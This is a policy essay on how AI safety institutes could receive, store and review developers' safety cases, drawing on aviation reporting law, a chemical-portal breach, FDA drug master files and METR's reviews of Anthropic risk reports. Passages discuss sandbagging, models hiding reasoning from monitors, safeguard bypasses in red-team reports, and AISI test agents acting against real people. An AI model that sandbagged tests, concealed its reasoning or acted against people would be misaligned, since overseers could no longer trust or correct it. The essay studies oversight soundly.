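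The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and of events outside the employee's work. It also excludes what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. It may exclude repeated violations with the same cause. The FAA can use the full text of a Big Five report as evidence. With other excluded reports, it may use basic facts such as the date and flight number to start an independent investigation, but not the rest of the report. The enforcement clause proposed for a British memorandum similarly makes an exception for knowingly false statements.

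Any party can leave the programme at any time, but the old terms still apply to reports already in progress. A rejected report loses its protection from both disclosure and enforcement. That rule would work badly for safety cases, because a developer could not know when it submitted one whether officials would keep it confidential. Officials should decide this before they read the document.

Besides the memorandum, a federal rule, Part 193, protects information submitted voluntarily to the FAA from disclosure. The FAA issued the rule in June 2001 (FAA, *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information*, 2001), and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* sets out its conditions. The FAA must find that the information is provided voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, that it helps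 the FAA do its job, and that withholding it is consistent with the FAA's responsibilities. For a continuing programme, the FAA publishes a proposal and takes comments before it grants protection. If it later withdraws the protection, documents it has already received stay protected.

Once the FAA has designated information in this way, it refuses freedom of information requests for that information. It may still publish summaries that don't identify anyone, or disclose the information to correct a continuing danger, pursue a criminal investigation or warn of threats to aviation. A court can also order disclosure. The protection covers only voluntary submissions, which excludes anything a company submits as a condition of doing business with the government. If CAISI had a similar rule, safety cases that an agency required before buying AI systems could be left unprotected.

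The U.S. Code forbids the FAA from publicly releasing identifiable reports from ASAP and similar programmes. In 2024 Congress extended the bar to cover information submitted for safety management systems, even where a regulation requires the system, and to bind other federal agencies that receive protected information from the FAA. No comparable statute covers safety cases that developers voluntarily submit to AISI or CAISI.

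These protections did not stop plaintiffs from obtaining ASAP reports. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, killing 49 people, plaintiffs asked the airline for its reports. Comair argued that without a legal privilege the programme would "wither and die". The court made Comair hand over the reports under a confidentiality order, as Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) describes. The rule restricted what the FAA could release, but it gave the airline no right to withhold its own copies from the plaintiffs. A developer would face the same problem, because a plaintiff could request the safety case directly from the company.

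Insurance Journal (2008) reported that Southwest Airlines, a pilots' union and the FAA had all backed Comair because they feared for the programme. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety group, called for legislation that would partly shield such reports in lawsuits, as cockpit voice recordings already are. The programme survived, and by December 2023 its participants included the Mayo Clinic and Madison Square Garden, which have their own aircraft, according to FAA's *Active ASAP Participants* (2023). In the first half of 2025, 292 members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation filed 1,072 reports, according to ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). A wider FAA system that pools confidential data from voluntary programmes also grew, from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44, covering 95 percent of large commercial airline operations, according to an audit, *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013).

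Evidently people will keep volunteering information even when a court might order its disclosure. But the figures measure use of the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program. They do not establish that the programme prevented accidents or that people took part because of legal protection. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) began with a complaint about two pilots who, within 24 hours of a mechanic's death, had asked to have the fatal accident accepted into the programme. The auditors found "inconsistent use and potential abuse", as quoted in AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*, and urged the FAA to collect reports in a central database and look for trends.

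The FAA's promise not to punish airlines and pilots is also valuable to them because it has the power to do so, whereas AISI has no penalties to waive. Aviation is therefore a better guide to writing the protections than to predicting how many developers they would persuade to submit documents.

### Secrecy and public scrutiny

Secrecy also stops outsiders from catching a mistake that the government has missed. Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it had misled the FAA about the flight control software later implicated in the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The FAA later cleared the aircraft to fly again, and Flyers Rights objected in *Boeing 737 MAX Documents FOIA Oral Argument on Thursday, April 20* that the agency wanted to keep secret everything Boeing had submitted for that decision. Six aviation safety experts supported the group in court. The FAA had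 trusted Boeing before the crashes, so it was reasonable to want independent engineers to check the new evidence.

*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, uses the same case to argue that companies' submissions can inform the public about serious risks and about whether agencies are doing their jobs. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part in the Argus Leader case, objected that the public could lose access "whenever government and business wish it so". His objection fits a voluntary scheme rather well, since AISI and a developer could agree on confidentiality. Both might want to avoid embarrassment, AISI because it depends on the developer's goodwill and the developer because it wants people to think its model is safe.

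Defenders of confidentiality can answer that a developer with no legal duty to submit may send nothing, so neither AISI nor the public would learn anything. Justice Gorsuch similarly wrote for the majority that private parties may need assurances before they will give the government information vital to its work. This is a good argument for protecting trade secrets, but a weaker one for protecting the rest of the document. It is weaker still if the developer tells customers that AISI has reviewed its model, because people who rely on that review are entitled to know something about it.

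Publishing a redacted version is the most direct compromise, but redacting a document after a request arrives often leaves little useful text. In the 737 MAX case, the FAA said that finer redactions would have released only meaningless fragments of sentences. A developer could instead write a public version alongside the confidential one, stating the objective, the main claims and the kinds of evidence behind them. AISI could check that the public version does not make the argument look stronger than it is.

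The proposed memorandum allows AISI to publish a one-page summary, which would give the public an independent judgement that a document by the developer cannot. Aviation officials can protect their sources by removing names, because there are many airlines and thousands of pilots. That will rarely work for frontier AI, which has so few developers that most readers could guess whose model it was. AISI should therefore name the developer and leave out the sensitive details.

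Legislators could read the full document. The American freedom of information law does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress, and committees of the British Parliament can take evidence in private. Few legislators could judge a capability test unaided, so they would need technical advisers who accept the same duty of confidentiality. Developers may worry about leaks, and a British MP who read a secret aloud in the Commons would be immune from a lawsuit. A committee could reduce this risk by reading the document on government premises without taking copies. It could then tell the public whether AISI had asked sensible questions and whether the developer had answered them.

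## Receiving and storing safety cases securely

A government that receives safety cases also needs a secure submission channel, because freedom of information exemptions let officials refuse to release a safety case but do not protect it from theft. American regulators have run comparable channels for years, including one for drug companies' manufacturing secrets and another for chemical plants' security plans. An intruder broke into the chemical plant channel in 2024.

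### Who might attack the channel, and for what

Foreign intelligence services, the most capable attackers, would want to know how a leading developer trains its models and how to get round its safeguards. Criminals are more likely to steal a safety case and threaten to publish it unless they are paid. An insider might leak one out of conviction or, probably more often, send it to the wrong person by mistake. A rival firm is unlikely to break into a government computer, but it could hire an official who has read the file. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI draws its staff from intelligence agencies, academia and tech companies. Some of them will presumably return to industry.

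The imaginary safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch contains a good deal that these attackers could use:

- The system description would show a rival how the developer trained the model. An attacker would learn that an AI assistant watches for misuse and would know to disguise their requests.
- With the test script, a rival could train a model to pass the tests, and an attacker could see which dangers nobody tested for.
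- The red-teamers' report may include working methods of bypassing the safeguards.
- The list of outside experts gives a foreign service people to recruit or threaten.

The thief could do harm with a working bypass without stealing the model, because in the sketch anyone with a free account can use it. A bypass is useful only until the developer fixes the weakness, whereas training methods may stay valuable for years. AISI's store would also be a better target than any one company's files, because it would contain the secrets of several competitors.

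### From sending to deletion

When a developer sends AISI a draft safety case, AISI needs to be sure who sent it. The usual tool is a pair of digital keys, long numbers that work only with each other. The developer keeps one key private and gives AISI the other, public key in advance. It signs the file with the private key, and AISI uses the public key to check the signature. The developer also needs to know that it is dealing with AISI. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* warned American water utilities that phone scammers were impersonating staff of CISA, the US government's cyber security agency. The two sides should therefore exchange public keys in person.

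The developer encrypts the file by scrambling it with AISI's public key, so that only someone with AISI's private key can read it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a gateway that receives companies' regulatory submissions and passes them to the right office. Companies that connect their computers directly to the gateway must sign each submission but may choose whether to encrypt the file itself, according to FDA's *Electronic Submission Gateway (ESG) NextGen AS2 Guide for Industry Users* (2026). AISI should require developers to both sign and encrypt the file.

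The FDA gateway decrypts files on arrival, unpacks them and scans them for viruses. An intruder who controlled the gateway might be able to read files as they passed through. AISI could prevent this by giving the private key only to its reviewers, but they would then have to scan each file themselves, on a computer isolated from the rest of the network.

A signature also shows whether anyone has altered the file. The developer's software computes the file's fingerprint, a short string of characters that would change if someone moved a single comma, and signs it. AISI then computes the fingerprint of the file it received and checks that the two match.

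AISI then sends a signed receipt. FDA's *Digital Certificates* explains that a recipient who has sent such a receipt cannot readily deny having received the document. If a journalist later accuses the developer of missing its deadline, the receipt shows whether it did. FDA's gateway sends a separate acknowledgement when a file reaches the right office, which would help with the common problem of documents going to the wrong official.

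FDA deactivates accounts after 60 days without a login, according to its *Electronic Submissions Gateway Next Generation (ESG NextGen)*. This rule would work badly for safety cases, because a developer that logged in only to submit one every six months would find its account deactivated each time, perhaps on the day of the deadline.

Next, an official classifies the document, which determines where AISI may store it and who may read it. British departments use three levels: Official, Secret and Top Secret. Most of a safety case probably belongs at Official with extra handling instructions, though a tested way to get the model to help with a biological weapon might be Secret. An unclassified document can still be confidential. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that a White House official said that the framework for voluntary model tests was unclassified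 but that the government would not publish it.

AISI should encrypt the stored file and keep the keys on a separate system, so an intruder who copies the file gets only scrambled data. Only the readers named in the memorandum should be able to open the file, each using a password and a physical device. The technicians who maintain the storage should not have the keys, or they could read everything without appearing on any list of readers.

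The system should log who opens which pages and when. Technicians should not be able to edit the log, and someone has to check it regularly. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular audits of bodies that review safety cases for regulators. An auditor could inspect the log without reading the safety cases.

Copies of a safety case are harder to control than the original. Backups, printouts, email attachments, reviewers' notes and text that an official pastes into an outside AI assistant can all contain the same secrets. AISI should keep a register of copies and put the reader's name on every page to make leaks easier to trace.

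AISI will need the safety case if the model later causes harm and investigators ask what the developer had claimed. But keeping the document longer gives thieves more chances to steal it. AISI could keep the main argument until two years after the developer withdraws the model, and delete working attack methods as soon as the review ends. Public records law may require it to keep some documents longer.

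Deleting a file often leaves its data on the disk and in backups. If AISI has encrypted each safety case with a separate key, it can destroy that key instead, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable. It still has to shred printouts and delete any decrypted copies. It can keep the safety case's fingerprint, which does not reveal the contents, to check later whether a document is the one it reviewed.

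If AISI suspects a break-in, it should tell the developer within a day, before it knows what the intruder took.

### The chemical portal breach

Until July 2023, American chemical plants sent their security documents to CISA through an online portal, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. These documents resemble parts of a safety case. A plant's vulnerability assessment covered its security weaknesses, and its site security plan described the fences, locks, alarms and cyber controls that addressed them. Plants also submitted the names and birth dates of people for the government to check for terrorist ties.

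An intruder got into the portal's Ivanti Connect Secure device, which provides remote access to a network, between 23 and 26 January 2024. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that the intruder installed a web shell, a hidden program for sending commands to a machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January and immediately took the system offline.

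CISA found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the device or took any data. It had encrypted everything in the portal, and the intruder's type of access did not extend to the keys. The incident is the best argument for storing keys separately, although the evidence comes from CISA's own investigation. CISA did not say who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chemical Facilities Warned of Possible Data Exfiltration Following CISA Breach* notes that the break-in came shortly after Ivanti reported that attackers, including Chinese state actors, were exploiting flaws in its products, but the timing doesn't establish who did it.

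CISA handled the notice less well. It wrote to the companies on 20 June, 146 days after it discovered the break-in. Its officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March, according to TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*, so some plant managers may have learned of it from the news. If a government took five months to tell a developer that someone might have its list of safeguard weaknesses, the developer would lose the chance to fix them before they could be exploited.

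The letter from CISA (2024) covers information that companies submitted from June 2007 onwards, so some of it may have been in the portal for more than 16 years. Deleting it earlier would have left less for an intruder to find. CISA could not contact the people it had vetted because it had no authority to collect their addresses, so it had to ask the companies to notify them or pass on their contact details. AISI and a developer should agree in advance who will warn the outside experts named in a safety case of a breach.

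CISA advises the rest of the American government on cyber security, and an intruder still got into its portal. AISI should plan for a similar breach of its own portal.

### Four designs

AISI could receive safety cases through an upload portal, an online reading room, visits to the developer or a classified network.

| Design | Security | Cost | Ease of review | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted upload portal | Fair, but reviewers' copies can spread | Low | High | The main argument and routine evidence |
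| Controlled online reading room | Good, though a reader can photograph the screen | Moderate | Fair | Unpublished test results, outlines of safeguards |
| Reading at the developer's premises | Very good against attacks on the government | Low to set up, high per visit | Poor | Working bypasses, detailed safeguard designs |
| Classified government network | Very good against outsiders | High | Good for cleared staff, impossible for others | Intelligence, and test results that governments classify |

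With an upload portal, reviewers download the safety case and can search it, annotate it and compare versions. In a reading room, they see the pages on screen but cannot download or print them. If the developer hosts the reading room, the government doesn't need a copy, but the developer can see which pages each reviewer opens and guess what worries them. AISI should therefore host the reading room itself.

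Having AISI staff read a safety case at the developer's premises protects it from a breach at AISI. But the developer controls the room, the computer and the hours of access, and could change the document between visits.

A classified network, the obvious choice for an intelligence agency, would exclude many of the people who need to read a safety case. The AI Security Institute does not require security vetting for every role and can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. The developer's engineers would also need clearance to read classified questions about their own model. According to UK government guidance for companies, managing clearances and sensitive data requires substantial staff time and software. In the United States, the testing agreements that NIST announced in May 2026 already support work in classified environments.

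Officials sometimes avoid having to protect sensitive information by asking for less detail. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for ideas from industry, requires responses to be unclassified and asks that they be "high level". This is sensible for a consultation, but a high-level safety case would leave out the evidence reviewers need to check.

### Splitting a 120-page safety case

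No single design suits a whole safety case, so the developer should split the document by sensitivity. To use illustrative numbers, suppose 25 people could open the document if AISI kept it all in one place: 12 reviewers, six policy officials, four technicians and three outside specialists.

| Part | Pages | Contents | Where people read it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 60 | System description, objective, main claims, types of evidence | Developer's website | Anyone |
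| Restricted | 48 | Full argument, unpublished test results, outline of safeguards | AISI's online reading room | 25 people |
| Premises only | 12 | Working bypasses, detailed filter design | Developer's London office | Three reviewers |

The split reduces the number of outsiders who can see the 12 most sensitive pages from 25 to three. Someone who broke into AISI's store could still steal the 48 restricted pages, but would not get a working bypass. The public part takes little effort to protect, and Buhl and colleagues already suggest that developers consider sharing redacted safety cases with researchers and the public.

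Each of the three reviewers visits the developer's office twice, once before AISI's questions are due and once to check the answers. If travel and security checks take two hours per visit and the developer spends another half hour checking the reviewers' notes for secrets, the visits add 3 × 2 × 2.5 = 15 hours, or about two working days. If the only suitable office were in California and each visit took two days of travel, they would add 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 working days, which would be hard to fit into a 30-day review. A developer without an office nearby should therefore use a locked room at AISI or a British embassy.

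The split also makes the review harder. The three reviewers cannot search the 12 pages from their desks or run a test described in them on their own computers. Their colleagues have to trust their judgement, and if one reviewer falls ill, only two people can discuss the evidence.

Some simple rules would reduce these problems. The developer should replace each removed passage with a numbered placeholder stating what the passage contains and which claim it supports. It should also give AISI the fingerprint of the 12 pages on the day it submits the rest. Reviewers can recompute the fingerprint at each visit to check whether anyone has changed a page. The developer must also keep those pages for as long as AISI keeps its part, so that AISI can consult them after an accident.

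Developers may be tempted to put embarrassing pages in the most restricted part of a safety case. AISI should accept a page there only if the developer can explain how an attacker would use it. A page admitting that the developer cut testing short would not qualify.

### Drug master files

Some evidence in a safety case may belong to another company. For instance, a supplier may sell a developer a filter that blocks dangerous requests but refuse to reveal how the filter works. The FDA solves this problem with the drug master file.

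A drug master file contains confidential details of how a company makes, processes, packages or stores a drug or one of its ingredients. For example, a packaging manufacturer that does not want to show its methods to the drug company it supplies can send them to FDA, as FDA's *Types of Drug Master Files (DMFs)* explains. It can then authorise the drug company to refer to the file in its own application, so that FDA can read the file without the drug company seeing it.

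The law does not require drug master files, and FDA neither approves nor disapproves them, according to FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)*. FDA reviews a file's technical contents only in connection with an application that refers to it, and publishes a list of the files it has received. A company can therefore voluntarily give a regulator its secrets, and the public can know that the file exists without reading it or mistaking its submission for an approval.

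The file's owner controls its use through letters of authorisation. Johnson (2026), in *Letters of Authorization*, explains that FDA cannot access a file without one. The owner writes a separate letter for each company, can limit it to particular products, and can later withdraw permission. Johnson gives a hypothetical example of the trouble a vague letter can cause. A supplier adds a second factory, which FDA has never inspected, to its file. The customer uses only the first factory, but FDA assumes that it uses both and declines to approve its drug. The supplier solves the problem with a new letter that names the first factory.

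AISI could copy this system. The filter company would send AISI its design, with a letter authorising AISI to consult the design when reviewing one named model. The letter should specify the version of the filter, since a developer might still be using an old one. Developers could also keep a file of their own on a monitoring system that protects several models, instead of describing it again in every safety case.

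The system would be less attractive to AI companies than to drug companies. A drug supplier has a strong reason to file because its customers need the FDA's approval to sell their products, whereas no developer needs AISI's approval. The developer would also be claiming that its model is safe based on evidence it had never seen. If AISI found a flaw in the filter, it would need the supplier's permission to explain the flaw to the developer, so the letter should give that permission in advance.

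### What is known about the British and American channels

Neither the AI Security Institute (AISI) nor CAISI appears to have publicly described how developers send it confidential documents. AISI has not said how Anthropic and OpenAI sent it the details of their safeguards or where it stored them.

There are a few clues about the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) systems. Its job advertisement *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* describes a security lead for its cloud systems whose work includes the secure handling of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are more valuable to a thief than a safety case, so a system secure enough for them should also be secure enough for documents. But the advertisement describes work that AISI wants done and may not have finished. In July 2026, AISI described how its engineers had used frontier models to look for configuration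 mistakes in its research platform. This was sensible because attackers can use such models for the same purpose.

It is unclear how widely the US government might share a safety case internally. The TRAINS Taskforce, which helps with CAISI's evaluations, had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Not all of them would necessarily see a safety case, but nothing public rules it out. The executive order of June 2026 left the security rules to a framework that remains secret.

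Both institutes could publish more without helping attackers. FDA publishes its gateway's addresses, the encryption methods it accepts and the order of its checks, and companies need this information to use the gateway. AISI could publish its public key, how long it keeps documents and how quickly it reports a breach, without disclosing its network layout or who holds its private keys.

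## Reviewing a submitted safety case and replying to the developer

Whoever reviews a safety case submitted to AISI has to decide how far to believe it. They have few examples to follow, because no government appears to have published a review of a safety case for frontier AI. The closest examples come from outside government. Since 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has reviewed parts of the long reports Anthropic publishes on the risks of its models. METR's experience is the best guide to what a review can catch and how long it takes.

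### A short argument about cyberattacks

A published template makes it possible to follow a review from start to finish. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. They break that broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test:

1. The developer picks the easiest routes to serious harm. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target.
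2. It chooses test tasks that need the same skills. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system.
3. It works out how well attackers of different skill do on those tasks, and sets a threshold.
4. It tests the model and argues that the testers got the best performance out of it.

The template also records the assumption behind each step, and "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

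The strongest models of 2026 are probably too capable for this argument, but it still suits smaller ones. Suppose a developer submits the following for a small model, with invented figures:

> 1. The model could most easily cause serious harm by helping a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
> 2. An apprentice solves 40% of our 50 capture-the-flag tasks.
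> 3. The model solves 12 of the 50, or 24%.
> 4. Our testers drew out the model's full ability.
> 5. Therefore the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

### Completeness, restatement and logic

The reviewer first checks that the submission includes the four parts and the list of withheld material, then compares the scope with the tests. In this example, the developer will let customers train the model further on their own data but tested only the model as sold. Noticing this on the first day rather than in the third week leaves more time to run the missing tests.

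Next, the reviewer restates the argument in a page or two and asks the developer to confirm it. Similarly, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) opens with a synopsis of Anthropic's case. Anthropic had considered nine ways its Claude Opus 4 model might sabotage people's work, and made three general claims: that the model was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR could not tell which evidence mattered most to these claims, and suggested that Anthropic specify which findings would change the conclusion if they were wrong. In the cyber example, claim 4 would change the conclusion, because a low score means little if the testers did not try hard.

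The reviewer then asks whether the conclusion could be false even if every claim were true. Here it could, because claims 1 to 4 concern breaking into computer systems, while claim 5 covers all cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues justify looking at the easiest routes by arguing that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But skills have no single order of difficulty, and a model that is poor at finding software flaws may write excellent phishing emails. The developer needs to either add an argument about phishing or narrow the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues also concede that their template covers how skilled an attacker becomes but not how many attacks they can launch.

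METR found a gap in the logic of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers, and concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that AI could run all the experiments and speed up progress enormously while humans still chose the direction. More testing would not have closed that gap, so checking the logic before the evidence saves work.

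### Sampling and reproducing the evidence

A reviewer cannot rerun every test in 30 days, so they should check the evidence on which the conclusion most depends and select it without the developer's help.

Both the threshold and the score in the example need checking. The 40% might come from apprentices who attempted the tasks or from experts' estimates. Goemans and colleagues prefer experiments, although volunteers lack a real attacker's motivation. They also warn that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

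The score of 12 out of 50 is less reassuring than it looks. If the tasks are a random sample of such problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%, only just under the threshold. Suppose the reviewers rerun a random half of the 38 tasks the model failed, with better tools and more attempts. The model solves 4 of these 19, which suggests it would solve about 8 of the 38. That would bring its total to 20 out of 50, or 40%, the same as an apprentice. With only four successes, the true figure could be quite different, but claim 4 has clearly failed because the developer's testers did not draw out the model's full ability.

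How hard testers should try to bring out a model's capabilities depends on the attacker. For skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues recommend repeatedly improving the prompts and tools and training the model further until the gains become small. They also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test, but think it very unlikely for the models of 2024. Their main check for sandbagging is to train the model on examples of success, but this can fail if the examples are poor.

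AISI may sometimes be unable to rerun cyber tests. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests. If a safety case had arrived in September, AISI might have had to say that it had not reproduced the cyber results.

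Outsiders cannot rerun other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model. In 2025 METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It managed to interview only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but AISI could copy the method with little effort.

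### Missing risks and questions

To look for missing risks, the reviewer lists the ways the model could cause harm without consulting the safety case, then compares the list with the case. Government reviewers have an advantage here. Goemans and colleagues point out that attack methods may be secret for national security reasons, and the AI Security Institute counts the ability to use security information among the strengths of state evaluators. A reviewer who cannot reveal a secret method can still ask the developer to run an extra test.

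The reviewer should also ask when the developer last checked that each safeguard was working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of that report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters) that it had not noticed earlier. An outsider reading about the filter during those months would have had no reason to doubt it.

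AISI has begun to describe what it expects good developers to do, and a reviewer can compare a safety case with those expectations. Its statement of 12 October 2026, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgently needed. AISI argues that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It therefore wants attention on how developers build and use models internally as well as on what they release. A safety case written only for the launch would come too late to address some of these risks.

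AISI hopes the practices will later inform formal technical standards, and says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A reviewer can ask why a developer departs from the practices, but should not fail a safety case for that alone, since the developer may have a better method.

A reviewer's questions can lead a developer to revise its submission. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought (its written reasoning). Such pressure matters because a model that learns to write innocent-looking reasoning may become harder to monitor. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic probably gave its first answer in good faith without having checked it.

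For the cyber example, AISI might send four questions:

- Did real apprentices attempt the 50 tasks, and how many of them?
- How does the score change after a customer trains the model further?
- Why does the argument leave out phishing?
- How many attempts and which tools did the testers give the model?

For each question, AISI should name the claim it concerns and state what AISI will conclude if the developer doesn't answer. Otherwise the developer may spend its ten days on the easiest questions.

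### Writing the opinion

METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the main conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion. An earlier version of the 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version had 9 minor and 3 significant issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier ones.

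On this scale, an opinion on the cyber argument might look like this, if the developer answers that the apprentice score was an expert estimate:

| Claim | Finding | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Easiest route to harm | Leaves out phishing | Significant |
| 2. Apprentices solve 40% | Experts estimated this, and nobody tested it | Significant |
| 3. Model solves 24% | The developer reported its own result correctly | None |
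| 4. Full ability drawn out | AISI's rerun suggests about 40% | Critical |
| 5. No unacceptable cyber risk | The safety case does not support this | |

The last row does not mean that the model is dangerous. The argument has failed, and nobody yet knows how great the risk is.

METR also distinguishes between agreeing with a conclusion and finding that the developer has established it. In May 2026, it agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a risky field of science. Based only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A government reviewing a safety case before release would not have evidence from months of public use, so the same document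 would deserve a much worse opinion.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

The evidence METR found inadequate was mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey couldn't distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%.

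Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no, and expected Anthropic to correct this. The mistake was small, but nobody could have found it from the published summary alone.

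Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case. Its part on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) has eight numbered claims, a core argument and a list of limitations. However, the report covers several models instead of one. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is not independent.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report under different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR had much wider access for the part on automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes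 the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

The wider access changed the result. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it found that the August report had understated how much AI research was speeding up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. The public version described a significant speed-up that had not reached a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company said exceeding two seemed plausible.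 METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was true of the central estimate, but it left readers more confident than Anthropic was. "Roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who has both versions of a safety case should therefore compare how confident the developer sounds in each.

### What redacted evidence can support

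METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published the same day, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is believable, since rivals who read how AI speeds up research may learn to do the same.

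Outsiders can check some of the reasoning. For example, Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), while an analysis that included other developers' models gave a figure of 1.4. Outsiders cannot check how METR interpreted the redacted evidence. This matters because METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders should not assume that it was either alarming or comforting. They have METR's word and a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

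A reviewer who receives a redacted document is in a weaker position than METR was. Suppose the cyber developer blacks out its 50 tasks and reveals only the scores. AISI can confirm that 24% is less than 40% and that the conclusion would follow if the tasks were a good measure. Because it cannot check whether they are, its opinion has to be conditional. If the hidden material supports a claim essential to the argument, AISI should say that it could not assess the conclusion.

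METR's 2025 review offers four tests for redactions: how much the developer removed, whether its stated reasons are sound, whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text bears on any disagreement. Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR thought they were justified. At METR's request, Anthropic summarised one redacted passage about differences between models. AISI could apply the same tests to the public version of any safety case it has read in full.

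### How review became paperwork in the Nimrod case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation for the government, found the safety case full of errors.

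BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave blamed all three:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". They included the risk of fire from a very hot air duct close to the fuel system. At the handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was complete.
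- The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. It later classed the fire risk as "tolerable" on a poor analysis.
- QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to a critical meeting, asked no searching questions, and signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case was only paperwork to them. AI developers and officials could easily come to think the same way after several releases without a disaster. METR reasonably gave some weight to months of harmless public use, but it did so after reading the argument, which it said was inadequate.

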